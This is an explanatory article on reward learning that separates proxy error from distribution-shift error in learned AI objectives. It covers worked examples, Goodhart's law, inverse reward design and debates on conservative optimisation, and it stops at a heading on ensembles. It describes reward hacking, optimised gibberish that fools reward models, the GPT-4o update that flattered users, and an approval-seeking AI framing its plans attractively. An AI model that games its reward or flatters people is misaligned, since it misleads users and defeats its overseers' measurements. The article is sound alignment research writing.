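# Separate discounts for proxy error and distribution-shift error in learned AI objectives

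## Two ways a learned reward can be wrong

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that its designers can recognise but cannot write down. People compare samples of the system's output, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score. Further training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it to train chatbots since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

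A reward model's score can be wrong for two reasons. The people who gave the feedback may have preferred the wrong thing, in which case even a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will train the system toward the wrong thing. Or their feedback may have been sound, but training has since led the system to produce outputs unlike any they compared, and the score for those outputs is little more than a guess. A developer who suspects that the score is too high can subtract a discount before relying on it. Whether to use one discount or two depends on how the two errors are defined and whether anyone can measure them separately.

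### From comparisons to an optimised policy

The usual model of a comparison goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Every output y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

When the two scores are equal (d = 0), the person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either option. A one-point lead raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

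Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that preference data can determine differences in reward but not its zero point. Developers choose the zero point by convention. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) normalized rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, while *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the average reward of its dataset's reference summaries to zero.

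The next stage trains the system itself, which the field calls a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. Write r̂ for the score from the trained reward model, π for the policy that results, and π_ref for a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

(average of r̂ over outputs from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over outputs from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes them than π_ref does. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An early paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, says one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the range where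 the reward is valid. So the standard recipe has discounted unfamiliar outputs from the start, but crudely, because it penalizes distance from π_ref whether or not the reward model is wrong about those outputs.

The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. Errors in r̂ sit inside the exponential, which will matter below.

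### Two splits of one gap

The true objective u is how good an output is by the designers' intended standard; nobody observes it directly. The label reward r_h is the score that the feedback process (raters, users or a written rule) gives an output, or would give if applied to it. The reference distribution μ is the distribution of outputs on which developers trained or checked the reward model. It is often close to π_ref, because the outputs that people compare tend to come from that model. E_μ and E_π denote averages over outputs from μ and from π.

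What a developer would like to know is the average gap between the learned reward and the truth on the outputs that the system now produces, E_π(r̂ − u). A positive gap means that the score is too high. (Liu and colleagues write u = r̂ + ε for the same relation, so that an overestimate is a negative ε, although their text calls it positive.)

One can split this gap by source:

E_π(r̂ − u) = E_π(r̂ − r_h) + E_π(r_h − u)

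The last term is the proxy error: the feedback itself departs from what the designers wanted. Or one can split the gap by place:

E_π(r̂ − u) = E_μ(r̂ − u) + (E_π(r̂ − u) − E_μ(r̂ − u))

The last term is the shift error, the amount by which the average gap grew when outputs began to come from π. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends reporting this increase to distinguish between a score that was inaccurate from the start and one that optimisation has made worse.

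The two errors come from splitting the same quantity in different ways, so they may overlap. Applying both splits at once shows which part they share.

| | Already there under μ | Growth from μ to π |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback against truth, r_h − u | Proxy error in the reference data | Overlap |
| Reward model against feedback, r̂ − r_h | Fitting error | Growth in the reward model's own error |

Proxy error is the whole upper row and shift error the whole right-hand column. Adding them counts the overlap twice and leaves out the fitting error, which comes from limited data or a limited model. Hence

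total gap = proxy error + shift error − overlap + fitting error

All these terms can be positive or negative. Raters can undervalue good work as well as overvalue bad work, and a negative term in one cell can hide a positive one in another.

Wahi notes that the gap also changes with the scale and offset of the learned reward. Comparisons don't determine the offset, so a statement such as "the reward is 0.3 too high" is meaningful only once r̂, r_h and u are on a common scale. Shift error is the less sensitive of the two errors. It changes with the scale of r̂, but a constant added to r̂ appears in both averages and cancels. A different constant for each prompt also cancels, provided the mix of prompts stays the same.

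### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can give three kinds of answer: plain and correct, flattering and wrong, or strange, meaning unlike any text the raters saw.

| Answer | u | r_h | r̂ | μ | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Flattering, wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Strange | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The reward model matches the raters' scores exactly on both kinds of answer in its data, so it scores flattery 0.6 too high, as they do. Raters would score the strange answer 0, but the reward model scores it 1.5 because its data contains no examples of that kind.

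During training, the average learned reward rises from 0.96 to 1.12, while the true value falls from 0.84 to 0.28. A developer who saw only the learned reward would conclude that the system had improved. The gap between the learned reward and the true value grows from 0.12 under μ, all of it from flattery, to 0.84 under π.

Proxy error under π is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because flattering answers now make up two fifths of the output. Shift error is 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72, which equals the rise in learned reward minus the change in true value, 0.16 − (−0.56). The overlap is the growth in proxy error as flattering answers rose from one fifth of the output to two fifths, 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. Fitting error is zero, so the total is 0.24 + 0.72 − 0.12 + 0 = 0.84. The rest of the shift error, 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60, is growth in the reward model's own error, all of it from strange answers.

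This kind of flattery appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that also endorsed users' doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among the probable causes. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. In the notation here, r_h exceeded u.

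### Why optimisation lands on overestimates

The chatbot drifted towards answers that the reward model overrated largely because choosing the highest-scoring answers favours those with upward errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is upward. In one of the paper's examples, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty options the average is about 2, as Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

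Choosing the action with the highest estimated value works less well when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates have noise of standard deviation 2, and five worth −20 each, whose estimates have noise of standard deviation 100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

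The exponential form of the optimised policy determines the size of this effect. Overestimating an output's reward by δ multiplies its probability, relative to a correctly scored output, by exp(δ/β). If the reference policy produces the strange answer once in a million times, the comparison data will very probably contain no examples of it. The strange answer scores 0.5 above the plain answer, so at β = 0.035 its odds against the plain answer are multiplied by about 1.6 million. It ends up twice as common as the plain answer, the same ratio as in the table. The zero under μ is therefore best read as meaning that the strange answer was too rare to appear in the data.

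The exact formula does not explain the growth in flattery. Flattering answers score 0.8 against 1 for plain ones, so an ideal optimiser would make them rarer. In real training, one set of weights produces all the answers, so training that changes some answers also changes others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to conversations where that reward had never applied. The four-cell identity holds for any π, regardless of how training produced it.

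Selection for high reward also determines whether an unfamiliar output is dangerous. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model gave random strings low scores but rated gibberish found by optimisation above good answers. A discount based only on how unusual an output is would treat the random strings and the optimised gibberish alike.

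Keeping π near μ does limit the damage, and Wahi derives by how much. If r̂ − u always lies within an interval of width M, then

|shift error| ≤ M · √(KL(π ‖ μ) / 2)

The argument first bounds the change in average error by M, the range of the error, times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, M is 1.5 and the total variation distance is 0.6, so the first step gives a bound of 0.9, reasonably close to the actual shift error of 0.72. The second step is much looser. When the strange answer has a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is about 5.2 and the bound is about 2.4, which exceeds the whole range of the error. Even at its tightest, the inequality bounds only the increase in error, not the 0.12 already present under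 μ.

### How the two errors relate to Goodhart's law

Writers on AI safety usually discuss these failures in terms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One involves interventions in a causal system (causal Goodhart), and another involves other agents with their own goals (adversarial Goodhart). The remaining two require only selection on an imperfect score. They resemble proxy error and shift error, though the match may not be exact.

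Regressional Goodhart is the simplest case of the optimizer's curse. The score equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed across outputs, with variances s² and σ², then on average a fraction σ²/(s² + σ²) of any lead in score is noise. When the variances are equal, that fraction is half. This failure is mild because the output with the highest score is still the best choice on average, as Arbital notes for a similar case.

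Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In "model insufficiency", the learned approximation is good enough on ordinary cases but fails on extreme ones. In a "change in regime", the relation itself is different in the extreme region, even if the learned version was right for the cases people had observed.

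The pairing fails in both directions. Noise in the regressional case can come from careless raters (r_h − u) or from a poorly fitted reward model (r̂ − r_h), so it doesn't specifically indicate proxy error. It also produces shift error, because selection raises the average gap even when every selected output is of a familiar kind. Wahi gives a small numerical example in which shift error becomes large without any noise. One answer makes up half of the base policy's output and has a true value of 0 but a score of 0.9. When a restricted optimiser, standing in for changes to a prompt, shifts towards that answer, the average true value falls from 0.31 to 0.04 and the gap between score and true value grows from 0.44 to 0.83, yet a check for unfamiliar outputs would find none.

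Extremal effects can belong to either source. The strange answer in the example is a case of model insufficiency and falls entirely under r̂ − r_h. But raters can also face a change in regime, for instance when answers become too long or too technical for them to check. Then r_h − u grows, and that growth is an overlap between the two errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a similar problem, with the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in deployment, optimising the reward can favour outputs that have only the spurious feature. The paper constructs a two-point case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive. One could equally well classify that failure as either error.

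Statistical learning theory offers a finer division of the reward model's own error. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go through the standard terms. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the ideal function, estimation error because the data are finite, and optimisation error because training stops short of the best fit. They treat misspecification, the mismatch between the formal objective and what the developer wants, as a separate matter, which is roughly the line between the two rows of the table above. The line is less firm than it looks. They add that one can regard estimation error as a second source of misspecification, since finite data specify the objective only on part of the input space. (A different division, in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), separates sampling error, reward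 shift and the error from estimating and clipping the KL penalty, and so cuts across both rows.)

Maier and colleagues also report results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on very strong optimisation. These results depend on extreme values, unlike the four cells, which depend on averages. If u has a heavier tail than the discrepancy r̂ − u, meaning that exceptionally good outputs are more common than exceptionally large errors, further optimisation keeps helping. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, further optimisation can become useless or harmful, and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody can inspect the tail of r̂ − u while u is hidden. Even so, the results matter for setting a safety margin, because a small average gap under μ is compatible with any of these outcomes.

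### What a separate margin would need

A developer who wants separate safety margins for proxy error and shift error needs a measurement of each error and a rule for combining them.

The error from strange answers is easy to measure, because the learned reward is easy to compute on any output and raters can label a fresh sample from π. In the example, those labels would average 0.52 against a learned reward of 1.12, so this error is 0.60. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this error. It treats overoptimisation as distribution shift and shows that a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate for later ones. It then refits the model as training proceeds, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble what the current policy produces. But a perfect refit would only bring r̂ down to r_h. The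 other 0.24, the gap between 0.52 and the true 0.28, would remain, and more labels from the same raters would not reveal it. OpenAI had this problem when it tested the flattering update on a small number of users before release and they seemed to like it.

Labels can therefore measure only part of shift error. Fresh labels reveal the growth in r̂ − r_h, but measuring the other part, overlap, requires a better source of information about u than the feedback process, such as experts with more time or a task with a checkable answer.

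Uncertainty estimates are a common substitute for measuring error directly, and they come in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that would remain no matter how much feedback was collected, as when raters split evenly over the same pair of answers. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model would reduce, and disagreement among several reward models is a common way to estimate it. Neither necessarily reflects proxy error. If raters all like the flattering answer and there are thousands of examples, both uncertainties are small, but the answer is still overvalued by 0.6.

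Arbital makes the point with three quantities that correspond to u, r_h and r̂: what people truly value, the formal target they give the system, and the system's current estimate of that target. A system that is unsure of its target may act cautiously, which can also happen to protect people from flaws in the target. As the system learns, its estimate approaches the target and the caution disappears, but the flaws remain. A margin built from epistemic uncertainty would likewise shrink as the data improve, while the proxy error would stay the same.

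Adding the two errors in the example gives 0.24 + 0.72 = 0.96, more than the actual gap of 0.84, because the overlap is counted twice. Taking only the larger error gives 0.72, which is too little. Because the errors are signed, their sum can also be too small, so adding them is not always the safe choice. Suppose that raters overvalue the reference outputs by 0.3 on average and judge the new outputs correctly, while the reward model matches the raters under μ and overshoots them by 0.3 under π. Proxy error under π is zero. The average gap is 0.3 under both distributions, so shift error is zero too. A developer who measured both errors perfectly and added them would subtract nothing, even though the reward is 0.3 too high. The missing 0.3 is an overlap of −0.3, and to correct for it the developer would have to know how far wrong the raters were on the reference outputs as well as on the new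 ones.

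## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

A developer who cannot measure proxy error and shift error separately might still estimate how uncertain the true objective is and set a single discount from that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this for rewards that a designer writes by hand. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

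In the running example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt. After deployment it meets lava, which she never considered, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot, so her choice of reward is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

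### The observation model

The paper describes a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and assumes that rewards are weighted sums of those features. Alice's written reward is r_h(ξ) = w_h · φ(ξ), where w_h is her list of weights. The true objective is u(ξ) = w · φ(ξ), where w is a list of weights the robot does not know. In the training environment M, a planner follows route ξ with probability proportional to exp(w_h · φ(ξ)). This distribution over routes is the reference distribution μ, and φ̄_h is the average feature list under μ.

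The central assumption is that a designer is likelier to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true objective:

P(w_h | w, M) = exp(k · w·φ̄_h) / Z(w)

The quantity w·φ̄_h is just E_μ(u), the average true value of the training behaviour. The number k expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. (The paper calls it β, which here stands for the KL coefficient.) At k = 0 she writes rewards at random, and as k grows she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the true weights after seeing the written ones:

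P(w | w_h, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(k · w·φ̄_h) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(k · w·φ̄(w′)) dw′

Here w′ runs over every reward that Alice could have written, and φ̄(w′) is the average feature list that each would have produced in M. Without Z(w), the posterior would favour any objective that scored all routes highly. Dividing by Z(w) makes the posterior depend on how well Alice's reward did compared with the alternatives.

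A small example shows what we can learn from the posterior. Suppose the training field has one dirt route and one grass route, k = 2, and four objectives are equally likely before Alice writes a reward. She can write only a reward that leads to the dirt route or one that leads to the grass route, and she chooses dirt.

| Candidate objective | Dirt route | Grass route | One lava cell | P(Alice's choice) | Posterior |
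|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt, lava harmful | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Prefers dirt, lava helpful | 1 | 0 | +10 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Prefers grass, lava harmful | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Prefers grass, lava helpful | 0 | 1 | +10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Her choice raises the probability that she prefers dirt from 50% to 88% but leaves the probability that lava is harmful at 50%. With k = 10, the first probability would rise to 99.995% and the second would still be 50%. The example also shows why the numerator is divided by Z(w). An objective that valued both routes at 5 would have a numerator of e¹⁰, about 22,000, but its Z(w) would be twice that, so it would give Alice's choice a probability of only one half.

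Computing Z(w) exactly means solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice could have written, which is usually impossible. The paper tries two approximations. The first plans with each of a finite sample of alternative rewards. The second replaces the alternative rewards with alternative routes, so that Z(w) becomes (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)ᵏ. This amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot plans in M with Alice's reward and treats the result as if she had demonstrated it k times.

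### Planning for the worst plausible objective

If the robot maximises the average reward over all candidate weights, it acts exactly as it would with the mean weights, so a posterior does not discount anything by itself. Suppose that in a new field a route over one lava cell saves time worth 4 points. Lava averages 0 in the table, so the robot crosses it. Hadfield-Menell made the same point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, saying that for all the robot knows, the strange terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

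The paper therefore draws sample weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the route that does best under the least favourable of them:

ξ* = the route ξ that maximises minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Crossing the lava now scores −10 + 4 = −6 relative to going round, so the robot goes round. The implied discount is the average value minus the worst value, which is 10 points for a lava cell and zero for terrain where all the samples agree.

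The minimum can be taken over the whole route or at each step. Taking it at each step is more cautious because the worst sample can differ from cell to cell. It was also much more reliable in the paper's preliminary tests, probably because different samples can then capture the danger of different terrain types. A minimum over whole routes needs a single sample that captures the danger of all of them.

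Worst-case planning has another problem, which is that reward has no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to one sampled reward doesn't change how it ranks behaviours, but it can make that sample the lowest, and the plan then depends on it. Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely for this reason. The solution is to choose a reference behaviour and give it the same value under every sample. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average feature list from training, the robot reverts to roughly its training behaviour. This worked best in the tests, where a route of the familiar kind usually existed. A third option, also tested, was to measure each route against all the others available. The data cannot settle which reference is right, so someone has to decide what the robot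 should do when it does not know what to do, and the size of every discount depends on that decision.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with the fraction for a robot that optimized the written reward literally.

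In two simple conditions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain. One condition only added lava to the test map. The other imitated reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a loophole in its reward. There, two sensors gave matching terrain readings throughout training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have fitted the training maps equally well, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

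The two harder conditions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot lava. In one condition, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier on those terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

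Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both simple conditions, and the results with the fitted linear reward were similar. Every method did worse with the classifier, which had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target and was fairly likely to label at least one on a whole map as the target. Inference and planning then relied on those labels, which made the uncertainty about lava harder to recover. This is a concern for language models, whose reward is a far more complicated function of the text than a weighted sum of 50 numbers. The experiments also had no human designers, and the researchers supplied the flawed rewards themselves, with the kind of flaws that the method assumes.

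### Which errors the posterior covers

In the simple lava condition, the arbitrary weight on lava is part of the reward that Alice wrote, so the error is r_h − u. This error is zero on the training maps, which contain no lava, and appears only when the robot goes somewhere new, so it belongs to the overlap between proxy error and shift error. In the condition with a fitted linear reward, Alice would presumably have scored lava badly if anyone had asked her. The error comes from the model extrapolating from other terrain, so it is r̂ − r_h and grows under shift. The posterior treats both errors the same way, because in each condition many sets of weights explain the training behaviour equally well but disagree about lava. One discount therefore covers both errors, without anyone having to decide which occurred.

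The discount almost vanishes in familiar conditions, which is right only if the written reward produced good behaviour there. Suppose birds nest on the dirt path, so the true objective prefers grass, but Alice does not know about them. She writes the reward that leads to dirt, watches the robot drive over the nests and sees nothing wrong. At k = 2, the posterior gives her mistaken preference a probability of 88%. At k = 10, hardly any sample would contradict her preference. The method would miss the raters' taste for flattery in the same way, because it takes the behaviour under μ as evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats designers' errors as independent, and leave systematic bias to future work.

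More data of the same kind can make this worse. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. It then combines these rewards using the same observation model. The method assumes that the separate rewards are independent given the true reward. Random mistakes then tend to cancel. But if Alice overlooks the birds in three environments like the one above, the odds in favour of dirt rise from e², about 7 to 1, to e⁶, about 400 to 1.

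### Asking the designer

Worst-case planning avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava if neither appeared in training. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests that a robot would do better to use its posterior to decide what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops that idea with an example about booking flights. Alice adjusts her agent's reward until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She also dislikes overnight flights, but never says so because the agent never wrongly picked one. Her final reward shows only which flight is best, not how she ranks the others, so ordinary inverse reward design cannot determine whether she would take a cheaper overnight flight next time.

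The active version offers her a small set of rewards and asks which is best. One might lead to a $6 overnight flight and another to an $8 daytime flight, both worse than the one she wanted. If she chooses the $8 flight, she shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how unpredictable her answer is now minus how unpredictable it would be if the true reward were known. The subtraction screens out questions that are unpredictable only because her answers would be noisy.

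In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. Asking helps with shift error because the system can measure a preference instead of applying a discount for not knowing it. But this works only for features that a question can bring up, such as the overnight flight, which somebody had to include among the options. It also does little for proxy error. Mindermann and colleagues generated the answers from the same formula that the inference assumes, so their simulated designer never had a consistent bias.

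A later batch version collects answers about several environments at once and combines them with risk-averse planning. On 12 × 12 grids, it came close to the best possible performance after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 for the active method. It needed about 40 when each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones. Until the robot had identified the true reward, the risk-averse planner earned less on average than an ordinary one, though its results varied less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a designer's reward and corrects it with feedback. The method assumes that the written reward errs on the optimistic side, but it still needed less data than learning a reward from scratch in a simulated pandemic meant to break that assumption.

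### Scalpel, laser or acid

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described a case in which avoiding everything new would mean giving up a better treatment. An AI has watched surgeons cut out tumours and has seen a score for each operation, based roughly on how few cancerous cells remained. It can now cut with a scalpel as the surgeons did, use a laser that removes the tumour more completely, or dissolve the patient in acid, which removes every cancerous cell. The laser and the acid are both unlike anything in the data, and both score higher than the scalpel. A discount for unfamiliarity alone could rule out both, leaving the AI to imitate the surgeons.

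Armstrong suggests looking at what else happened after high-scoring operations. The patients tended to live for years afterwards and to thank the surgeon. They also paid more tax and were more likely to develop dementia, because they lived longer. An AI that maximises the score while keeping the distribution of these outcomes roughly as it was will choose the laser over the acid. It will also do some foolish things, such as keeping the risk of dementia from falling and reminding patients to file their tax returns.

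So the AI should ask people which departures from its data it may ignore. They might tell it that a cheap, painless operation with a quick discharge would be fine even though no operation in the data was like that. It can then optimize those features, and stop when they begin to appear without the other signs of a good result, as when "no pain" is achieved by permanent sedation. Armstrong contrasts this gradual relaxation with what he calls the maximal conservatism of inverse reward design. The comparison is a little harsh, since the 2017 paper itself recommends follow-up questions, but it fits the planner the paper tested.

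Each permission replaces part of the discount for shift with somebody's judgement. If that judgement is wrong, it introduces proxy error with no discount. Armstrong partly anticipates this. He wants the AI to assume that people underestimate their own uncertainty and to treat their answers as a noisy and biased signal, especially because an AI seeking approval may come to describe its plans in ways that people find attractive. He does not say how large the allowance for bias should be, and the operations in the data give no way to estimate it.

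### Does a mixture of objectives survive optimisation?

Armstrong has argued more generally that an AI can avoid Goodhart problems by maximising expected value, provided that its beliefs include all the relevant uncertainty about what people want. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes this. He asks why it would be safe to optimise an average of many roughly correct objectives if it is unsafe to optimise one, since the average is itself only roughly correct.

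Bayesian guarantees usually depend on realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis under consideration is true. Inverse reward design needs its candidate rewards to include at least a good approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described related experiments in which robots that lacked relevant features could end up "confidently wrong", while irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robots eventually ruled them out.

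Armstrong replied that he defines the desired objective as the output of a specified process that starts from human preferences, so the set contains it by definition and realizability holds. The set must then be enormous, and Demski doubted that a practical system could hold it. He also doubted that people have an exact utility function for it to contain. A reader's comment under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests a weaker requirement, that every plan that is unacceptable under the true objective is also unacceptable under at least one candidate in the set. This helps only if the system rejects any plan that is unacceptable under even one candidate.

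Demski also wants calibration, meaning that no systematic correction would improve the system's estimates. If options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates of them. Calibration deals with much of regressional Goodhart, but Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration when no hypothesis is true. A learner can also calibrate only on cases whose outcomes it has seen, and extreme options are rare. Its corrections come from feedback, so at best it becomes well calibrated about r_h.

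Even if the true objective is among the candidates, maximising their average may not protect it. Suppose that every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has probability p. An outcome that is worthless by the true objective and perfect by all the others averages 1 − p. An outcome with the opposite scores averages p. If p is below one half, the optimiser will choose the first outcome over the second. Demski expects real cases to be less severe than this worst case, because candidates that fit the same data will agree about a lot. But they agree mainly about familiar options. Their scores vary more among unfamiliar ones, so a strong optimiser is likely to find its highest average there, at an option that scores very high on most candidates and very low on a few.

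A worst-case planner is much less exposed to this because one sample can block a plan, so the true objective only has to appear among the samples. If its posterior probability is 1%, a set of 100 samples includes it 63% of the time, and a set of 300 includes it 95% of the time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops the probabilities and trains against a set of plausible rewards. Demski mentions the milder remedy of multiplying the candidates' values together, each raised to the power of its probability, so that no gain under the other candidates can make up for a zero.

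Armstrong replies that the one-half threshold assumes value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any key ingredient ruins the outcome, sacrificing one is rarely worth it. His *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* models this with an AI that knows people care about 5 variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises it to √x. If the AI maximises the average of the 5 known variables, it spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. If value is instead the minimum over all the variables that matter, an AI that maximises expected value spreads its budget evenly, raising all 1,005 variables to about 1.

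Some variables in the model are "stiff" and take 40 times as many resources to raise. When there are only a few, the AI neglects them on the chance that none of them matters. With 40 of them, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the AI starts raising them all. This caution comes entirely from the definition of value, with no special rule for planning. It sacrifices a lot, as the fall from 14 to 1 shows. As Armstrong concedes, it also requires a complete list of variables and the knowledge that more of each is better.

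Armstrong returned to the subject in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, which accepts that the problem remains whenever the list omits or miscategorizes a key variable, for instance by treating a necessity as something the AI can trade away. The essay also argues against taking a minimum over candidate objectives, as inverse reward design does. If one necessary variable is already negative, such a planner will reduce another good thing almost to zero for a tiny chance of raising the negative variable. Armstrong argues that any sound reason for preferring the minimum is information that should be included in the average.

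Hadfield-Menell's defence of risk aversion is close to Armstrong's view. He told AXRP that risk aversion stands in for knowledge his symmetric prior left out, namely that surprises are more often catastrophic than wonderful. Both would accept an average over a prior that correctly captured this asymmetry, but they disagree about whether anyone can write that prior down. For learned rewards, this seems doubtful. A commenter on Armstrong's essay illustrates another reason to keep the minimum with a minefield. If an enemy chose where to put the mines, a driver should plan for the worst placement. Optimising against a reward model can have a similar effect without an enemy, because it favours actions whose reward the model overestimates.

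### Correcting for the size of the search

The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options the system compares, but none of these rules depends on that number. Roger Dearnaley proposes a correction that does. If the errors in 40 estimates are independent and normally distributed, about one estimate will be at least two standard deviations too high, and the system will probably choose that option if the true values are close. Dearnaley would therefore subtract two standard deviations from every estimate before choosing. For 200,000 options he subtracts five, which is a little more than necessary because the largest of that many errors averages about 4.5 standard deviations.

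The correction should count only options with a realistic chance of winning. Dearnaley proposes drawing error bars around every estimate, discarding the options whose bars fall below the leader's, recalculating the correction for the smaller number, and repeating until the number stops changing. Correlated errors reduce the effective number further. The procedure needs both a probability for each hypothesis and an error bar on that probability. Economists call uncertainty about the odds Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and distinguish it from risk, where the odds are known. The distinction is irrelevant to accepting or refusing a single bet, but it matters when a system chooses among many, because the optimizer's curse favours bets with uncertain odds.

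Unlike worst-case planning, the correction gives a principled way to set the size of a discount. But it depends on the number of options, and a policy trained by many small updates never chooses from a list, so the effective number is a guess. Dearnaley also assumes the average error is zero, arguing that the system would already have corrected any bias it could compute. The correction therefore does not cover a bias that all the raters share.

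## Reward model ensembles: discounting disagreement

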